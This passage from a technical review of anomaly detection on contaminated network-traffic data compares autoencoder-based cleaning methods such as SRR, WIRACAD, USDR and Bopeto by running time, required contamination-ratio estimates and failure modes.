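SRR stands out on trucks, where its AUPRC was slightly higher at 45.9% contamination than at 1.7%. Donné and colleagues kept the settings from the first experiment, so they did not retune SRR for the heavier contamination. On servers, its advantage over the plain autoencoder at the highest ratio was only about five percentage points. (The effect of contamination also varied between servers, possibly with how tightly the anomalies cluster.)

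The robust deep autoencoder lost less performance than the plain one on trucks at 6.4% contamination, but lost far more at 45.9%. This would be expected, since the method assumes anomalies are rare enough to fit in a sparse table.

However, Donné and colleagues raised α by removing normal records, so a shortage of normal data may account for part of these losses. Raising α from 1.7% to 45.9% on trucks means discarding about 98% of the normal records, which leaves at most about 1,500. Even reaching 6.4% requires discarding three quarters. Training on the same reduced sets without the anomalies would show the effect of that shortage.

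### The cost of repeated training

Donné and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop with a graphics processor. WIRACAD splits the data into folds and trains an autoencoder on each fold in every round, so three folds and four rounds require 12 autoencoders, and five folds and ten rounds require 50. WIRACAD took 607 seconds on the server data, compared with 42 for the plain autoencoder, 156 for SRR and 172 for USDR. On the truck data, SRR and USDR were both slightly faster than the plain autoencoder, because running time depends heavily on the settings that tuning selects.

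These times exclude tuning. Each method designed for contamination had 40 tuning trials, scored with labels. If every trial of WIRACAD took as long as the final one, tuning it on the servers would take nearly seven hours per data split. An operator without labels could not choose settings this way.

Repeated cleaning can take less compute if the models that do it are simple. In the original SRR, Yoon and colleagues use five simple density models and update the selection only eight times in the first 500 epochs. Bopeto needs to train one autoencoder for only ten epochs. Masakuna and colleagues report that Bopeto took about 10 minutes per dataset, compared with about 40 minutes to train the detectors afterwards.

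### What an operator has to supply

Latent outlier exposure, SRR and DUAD all use the contamination ratio. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues that methods which assume a known ratio need tuning for each dataset and can fail badly as contamination rises. No default ratio is safe either. Earlier work often assumed 10%, while the median share of anomalies in the 57 ADBench datasets is 5%, according to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*. An intruder who sends few flows could account for far less than 5% of the data.

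Other methods avoid α but need something else. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber, 2023) introduced USDR, which assumes only that most records are normal. USDR ranks records by how suspicious they are, but Ulmer and colleagues deliberately left open how many to remove, so an operator who has to choose that number must guess α again.

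Bopeto sets its cleaning cutoff automatically, but its tests used a fifth of the test data to set the detectors' thresholds and check when to stop training. Choosing a threshold this way normally requires labels, and an operator with labels could train only on the records labelled normal and avoid much of the contamination problem.

FLANDRE, the method of Kamiguchi and Nishio, needs to know which gateway each flow came from, and EPHAD needs outside evidence about each record.

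Methods that use labelled attacks may need only a few. *RoSAS* (2023) used 30 labelled anomalies per dataset and tested contamination from 0% to 8% on eleven datasets. Its AUPRC generally fell as contamination rose, but it was usually more robust than its competitors. On a port-scan dataset, most of the detectors were stable. This is surprising because a network should easily learn many similar flows, but their similarity may also make each labelled scan more informative.

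### When the stated contamination ratio is wrong

Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested isolation forest, LOF and the one-class SVM with wrong values of α on six datasets. The detectors mostly still performed well, and some did better with a wrong value than with the true one. Accuracy fell with wrong values, as the researchers had expected, for all three detectors on card fraud data and for isolation forest on one network dataset.

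Yet the 2026 Bopeto paper, which has the same lead author, calls reliance on operators' estimates of α "a severe point of failure". *Anomaly Detection with Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection for Contaminated Training Data* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a wrong ratio can severely degrade performance.

Part of the disagreement arises because common implementations of isolation forest and LOF use the ratio only to set the threshold, so that the detector flags that share of the training data. The earlier example with two bell curves shows why a wrong ratio can then help. Contamination is 5%, and the mean log error is 0 for normal flows and 2.5 for attacks. The last column assumes a test set with equal numbers of each, since Masakuna and colleagues measured accuracy on balanced data.

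| Stated α | Attacks missed | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 0.04% | 60% |
| 5% (true) | 34% | 1.8% | 82% |
| 10% | 17% | 6.2% | 88% |
| 30% | 3% | 26% | 85% |

Setting the ratio to six times its true value gives better accuracy than setting it correctly, because half of the test records are attacks. On live traffic, where attacks are rare, flagging 26% of normal flows would make the detector useless. Setting the ratio too low hurts performance even on the balanced test. The 2024 study therefore suggests that moderate overestimates are tolerable, but it doesn't show that α is unimportant, and it included no autoencoders or other deep models.

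When α affects training, the evidence also favours guessing high. Yoon and colleagues found that SRR worked best when each of its models could reject between one and two times the true share of anomalies. With lower rejection rates, SRR performed worse but still beat the alternatives. Qiu and colleagues found that soft latent outlier exposure was especially robust when the assumed ratio was too high.

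Lee and colleagues explain the benefit of rejecting more records by comparing how much of each class's total error remains after rejection:

R = (share of normal error kept) − (share of anomaly error kept).

This is largest at the cutoff τ where

sₙ(τ) / sₐ(τ) = E[sₙ] / E[sₐ].

The left side compares how common the error τ is among normal records and among anomalies, and the right side compares the average errors of the two classes. On images of handwritten sixes, rejecting 20% of the records gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.928 for 10%. But the formula does not always give a rejection rate above α. In the bell-curve example it would reject about 4.2%, slightly less than the true contamination rate of 5%. It also gives both classes equal weight however rare the attacks are, so it can reject many normal records to remove a few attacks.

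Their own method starts without any stated ratio. Early in training, it rejects records whose error exceeds

median + 3.5 × MAD / 0.6745,

where MAD is the median distance of the errors from their median. In the earlier batch of ten flows, the cutoff is 1.13 early in training, which removes both the port scan and the nightly backup. After the network has learned the scan, the cutoff is 0.41, which removes only the backup. Estimating the cutoff from the data solves the problem of an unknown α, but not the problem of attacks that already have low errors.

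An operator can also estimate α before training. *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2022) infers a range of likely values from anomaly scores, and its estimates were close to the true value on several of 22 datasets. It also found that detectors sometimes did better with a slightly wrong α, because they had ranked some records incorrectly.

*Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints* (2023) instead asks people to label 40 records, and most of its estimates were accurate for true ratios between 1% and 45%. Choosing the 40 at random would work poorly for rare attacks, because at α = 1% there is a 67% chance that none of them is an attack.

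### Requirements, costs and failures

In the first experiment by Donné and colleagues, the running times for the robust deep autoencoder, WIRACAD, SRR and USDR are multiples of the plain autoencoder's time.

| Method | What it requires | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with EntropyStop | Attacks with larger errors than normal records early in training | Under 8% of normal training time on average | The network learns common attacks before rare normal behaviour |
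| Robust deep autoencoder | A suitable λ, usually found with labels | 0.8 to 1.8 times | The network copies attacks before the first split, or attacks are too common |
| WIRACAD | A useful first ranking by error | 3 to 40 times; often 12 to 50 autoencoders | Attacks have lower errors than unusual normal records |
| Latent outlier exposure | α, at least roughly | One training run, with a ranking in every batch | It labels many normal records as attacks |
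| Penalised autoencoder (DAE-LR) | A suitable λ | One training run | Attacks are common enough to outweigh the penalty |
| AE-SAD and RoSAS | Some labelled attacks | One training run, plus labelling | Hidden attacks differ from the labelled ones |
| SRR | α, or an estimate from the scores | 0.9 to 4 times | Similar attacks appear in every subset and score as normal |
| USDR | A normal majority and a removal cutoff | 0.7 to 5 times; 5 to 50 models | Other copies of an attack remain when one is left out |
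| Bopeto | Attacks that the network learns unusually | Ten epochs, about 10 minutes in its tests | Contamination exceeds about 23%, or attacks are learned like normal traffic |
| FLANDRE | Data separated by gateway, with most gateways clean | Repeated training at every gateway | Most gateways contain attacks, or clean gateways differ greatly |
| EPHAD | Independent evidence about each record | No retraining | The evidence is less reliable than the detector |
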